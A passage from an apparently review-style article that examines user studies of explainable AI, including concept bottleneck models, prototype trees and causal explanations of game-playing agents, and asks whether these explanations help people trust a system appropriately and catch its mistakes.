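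Roy and colleagues conclude that the explanations led to appropriate trust, because agreement rose significantly only where the system was right, but they did not design the study to test automation bias, the tendency to accept an answer because a machine gave it. Even with explanations, people might not improve on the real system's accuracy. If they accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the study when the system was 92% accurate, they would get about 12% of questions wrong without explanations and about 8% with them, which is no better than accepting every answer.

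The study also can't show how much the cutset network contributed. Both groups saw the same answers, but only one saw explanations. The explanations included buttons that jumped to the relevant segments of the video, which would save time even if people ignored the probabilities. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that the image network alone could produce such segments, although they expect these to be less accurate.

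*CX-ToM* (2021) reports a better result on catching mistakes. Its explanations describe the steps an And-Or graph takes to reach a conclusion, and they adapt to what each user seems to understand. In a study of 120 people, they improved both justified trust in the system's successes and justified distrust of its failures, compared with saliency maps or the answers alone. Adapting the explanations to each user may have helped as much as the graph did.

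### Concepts that people can correct

The correction experiments by Koh and colleagues used dataset labels in place of a person. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested corrections by real users in two studies with 705 participants in total. One group of participants judged whether emails were fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure". The other distinguished two species of sparrow, using concepts such as "striped chest". Each person classified ten items, two of which the system got wrong, and received no feedback. The table shows how often people were right:

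| Help from the system | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and six concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and six concepts that people could correct | 83% | 83% |

People did better with either concept display than with no help, but neither display was significantly better overall than showing only the system's answer. People would have scored 80% by accepting every answer, so people using the system did only slightly better than the system by itself.

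Seeing the system's concepts helped people when it misclassified an email. Those who saw the concepts but could not change them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the system's answer. On the sparrow task, the significant gains over no help came from items the system had classified correctly.

People didn't correct concepts often, but when they did, it was usually for good reason. On sparrows, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones. On emails, where the concepts were more subjective, they changed 22% of the wrong ones and 9% of the right ones. About a third of the people who could correct concepts never did. Leaving them out raised accuracy on sparrows to 86%, just enough to be significantly better than when people saw the answer alone. The people who remained may have been more careful, but Bogani and colleagues doubt that this fully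 explains the gain, because leaving out people who never corrected concepts made no difference on emails.

They advise using such systems for tasks where people are unsure of the answer and the concepts are easy to verify. This agrees with the user studies in Turek's slides, where explanations helped only on hard tasks. Conditions in the sparrow study were favourable in another way, because the researchers checked the labels by hand and used only photographs in which every concept was visible.

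### Trees that persuade

Wan and colleagues ran three surveys on their neural-backed trees, with a tree that sorts small photographs into ten classes. In the first, people saw explanations for three predictions and had to pick the wrong prediction. They were right in 237 of 600 responses when shown the tree's path, and in 87 of 600 when shown saliency maps and class probabilities. Guessing would have given about 200. The saliency result is so far below chance that something in that condition probably misled people, which makes it a poor baseline for Wan and colleagues' claim that the tree is nearly three times better.

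The tree's result is somewhat better than it looks, because the survey hid the last fork, where about 37% of the tree's errors occur, and people could only guess about those. If the same share of errors in the survey images occurred at that fork, people found about 43% of the errors they could have detected from the visible path.

In the second survey, people classified very blurred images with suggestions from the tree and from a plain network with a saliency map. The two models disagreed on every image, and each was right on 30% of them. People followed the tree 52% of the time and the network 28% of the time. Wan and colleagues present this as improved trust, but the models were equally accurate, so people had no reason to trust the tree more. People classified 42.5% of the images correctly, more than either model did, so they were not following the tree blindly.

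The third survey asked which explanation people trusted more when both models gave the same answer. Among those who chose one, 65.9% preferred the tree's explanation, and 73.5% did when the shared answer was wrong.

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, tested prototype trees and three other designs in studies with 950 crowdworkers. On bird photographs, the researchers first asked whether people believed a prediction after seeing its explanation. In a separate test, people had to identify the right answer among four. The table gives results for that test only on photographs that the model had classified correctly:

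| Explanation | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Right answer identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map (GradCAM) | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| Map of evidence from small patches (BagNet) | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| Prototypes without a tree (ProtoPNet) | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| Prototype tree (ProtoTree) | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

People believed most of the wrong predictions whichever explanation they saw. With the prototype tree, they believed wrong predictions almost as often as right ones, and identified the right answer only slightly more often than the 25% expected from guessing. With the saliency map, the share of right answers fell from 71.2% to 26.4% on photographs that the model had misclassified.

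People seem to have struggled with the prototypes. Their ratings of how closely a prototype matched a photograph had a correlation of only 0.06 with the model's own scores, and people can't check a path that depends on a match they can't see. The tree structure was not the obstacle, since people answered 86.5% of questions about a simple decision tree correctly.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that people give unreliable answers when asked for fine-grained ratings, and that the HIVE tests did not show people the models' match scores. These are fair criticisms of the ratings, but Kim and colleagues also ran a version in which people only had to point to the first step they disagreed with. These participants judged 52.8% of the tree's predictions correctly, not significantly better than the 50% expected by chance.

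People valued the explanations anyway. In exchange for giving them up, they wanted a model that was 6.2% more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9% more accurate for high-risk ones.

### Learning when a game-playing agent fails

Two other teams in the DARPA programme were more successful at helping people understand a system's failures. Both worked with agents that learn to play video games by trial and error, and both gave participants considerable guidance.

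Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) describe the Charles River team's work in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*. The team built a separate causal model of each agent. The model's inputs were facts a player would recognise, such as the number of enemies, and its outputs were the agent's actions. To gather data, the team changed one feature of the game at a time and recorded how the agent responded.

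The researchers' first agent, trained on the Atari game Amidar, seemed to dodge enemies skilfully, but the method could not produce a sensible explanation of its moves. They then removed enemies, marked parts of the board as already visited and moved the player elsewhere, and the agent's score fell sharply each time. The agent had memorised good moves for familiar situations, so "it turned to avoid the enemy" would have been a convincing but false explanation.

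Even an accurate causal model does not determine which cause an explanation should mention. Druce and colleagues use an example from philosophy in which some flowers die because nobody watered them. The gardener or the Queen of England could have saved them, but people count only the gardener's failure as a cause. The team found no general way to rank causes by how relevant people would find them.

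In the final study, people defended a base in the strategy game StarCraft II and could hand half of their soldiers to an agent. The researchers had planted failures in the agent, such as making it stop attacking if an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and the number of soldiers was odd. After seeing the explanations, people understood the agent better, made better choices about when to use it and scored higher. They also often used their own soldiers to draw enemies out of the bottom left quarter so that the agent would not fail. The team found no evidence that people improved without explanations.

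This is good evidence that causal explanations can teach people when to rely on a system. However, the participants had taken a tutorial in which they read explanations aloud and discussed them, which may have contributed to the gains. Planted failures are also easier to explain than most natural ones because they follow an exact rule.

Wrong beliefs about the agent were hard to correct. Some players dismissed the agent as "terrible" after a few failures. Others understood a correct explanation but rejected it because no human would fail that way. Many attributed human motives to the agent, such as fear of big enemies, when it was following a simple rule like attacking the nearest one. Contrasting examples of good and bad play helped correct these beliefs.

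Researchers at Oregon State University began by comparing types of explanation. *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes a study in which 124 people watched an agent make 14 decisions in a simple strategy game. One group saw saliency maps, one saw bars showing the rewards the agent expected, one saw both and one saw neither. Only the group that saw both described the agent's reasoning significantly better than the group that saw neither. In every group, success at predicting the agent's next move varied widely between decisions, and no group clearly improved with practice.

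The team suspected that people could not form a coherent picture of an agent that lacked a coherent model of the game, so they built an agent that predicts the results of its possible moves and searches through them as a tree. The tree is a faithful explanation because the agent uses it to choose its move, but it is too large to show in full. In a study of 22 people, those who saw the tree made 48 statements about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanations, compared with 20 from those who saw an agent without such a model. These counts show that people used the tree, which also gave them more to talk about, but they don't measure whether the statements were correct.

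The largest improvement came from changing what people did with the explanations. The team adapted the after-action review, a US Army procedure for learning from exercises. At each step, people predict what the agent should do, watch what it does, study the explanation, and write down why it acted as it did and what they would change. When everyone had the same explanations, people who followed this procedure reported 13.2 problems on average, compared with 6.3 for the others. A larger share of their reports were correct, and they were almost six times as likely to find any particular one of the agent's ten known flaws, according to Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*.

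Dodge and colleagues conclude that using explanations is a form of learning. This suggests using hybrids differently from the way the cooking-video study did. A developer or trainer could spend an hour with the explanations to find out where a system fails, then tell its users which answers to check. A worker with a few seconds for each answer can't do this every time.

### Experts, large models and real stakes

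Most of these participants were crowdworkers, students or gamers. The cutset network corrected the most errors on Roy and colleagues' laboratory videos, but they did not test those videos on people because the questions would have required experts. Furby and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, recruited dermatology experts, who diagnosed ten skin images using concepts they could adjust. But as Bogani and colleagues point out, the study had no group that worked unaided or saw only the system's answer, so it can't isolate the effect of the concepts.

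AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes other projects in which popular general-purpose explanation methods did not improve the performance of specialists in online fraud or in matching papers to peer reviewers. These projects did not cover hybrids, but they are a reason not to assume that gains among lay people will carry over to experts.

The explanations tested with people were also small. Bogani and colleagues limited their model to six concepts to avoid overloading people, whereas the usual concept bottleneck model for birds has 112. The full prototype tree, with 511 decision nodes, overwhelmed people in pilot tests, so Kim and colleagues asked participants to judge only the last two decisions on a path. Druce and colleagues had to simplify their first StarCraft task because nobody could learn the agent's behaviour in the hour available.

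Participants had little to lose from a wrong answer. In the studies by Bogani and colleagues, the five most accurate people in each group won £5. But the intelligence analyst who spoke to Gunning would be blamed for a wrong recommendation, so she might study an explanation more carefully than a crowdworker would, or ignore it and go straight to the evidence.

To test whether explanations help such experts catch mistakes, researchers would have to ask each expert to judge many more than four wrong answers. With four per person and as much variation as in the cooking-video study, they would need about 300 people in each group to detect a change of 5 percentage points in the share of mistakes caught, and few fields could supply 600 experts.
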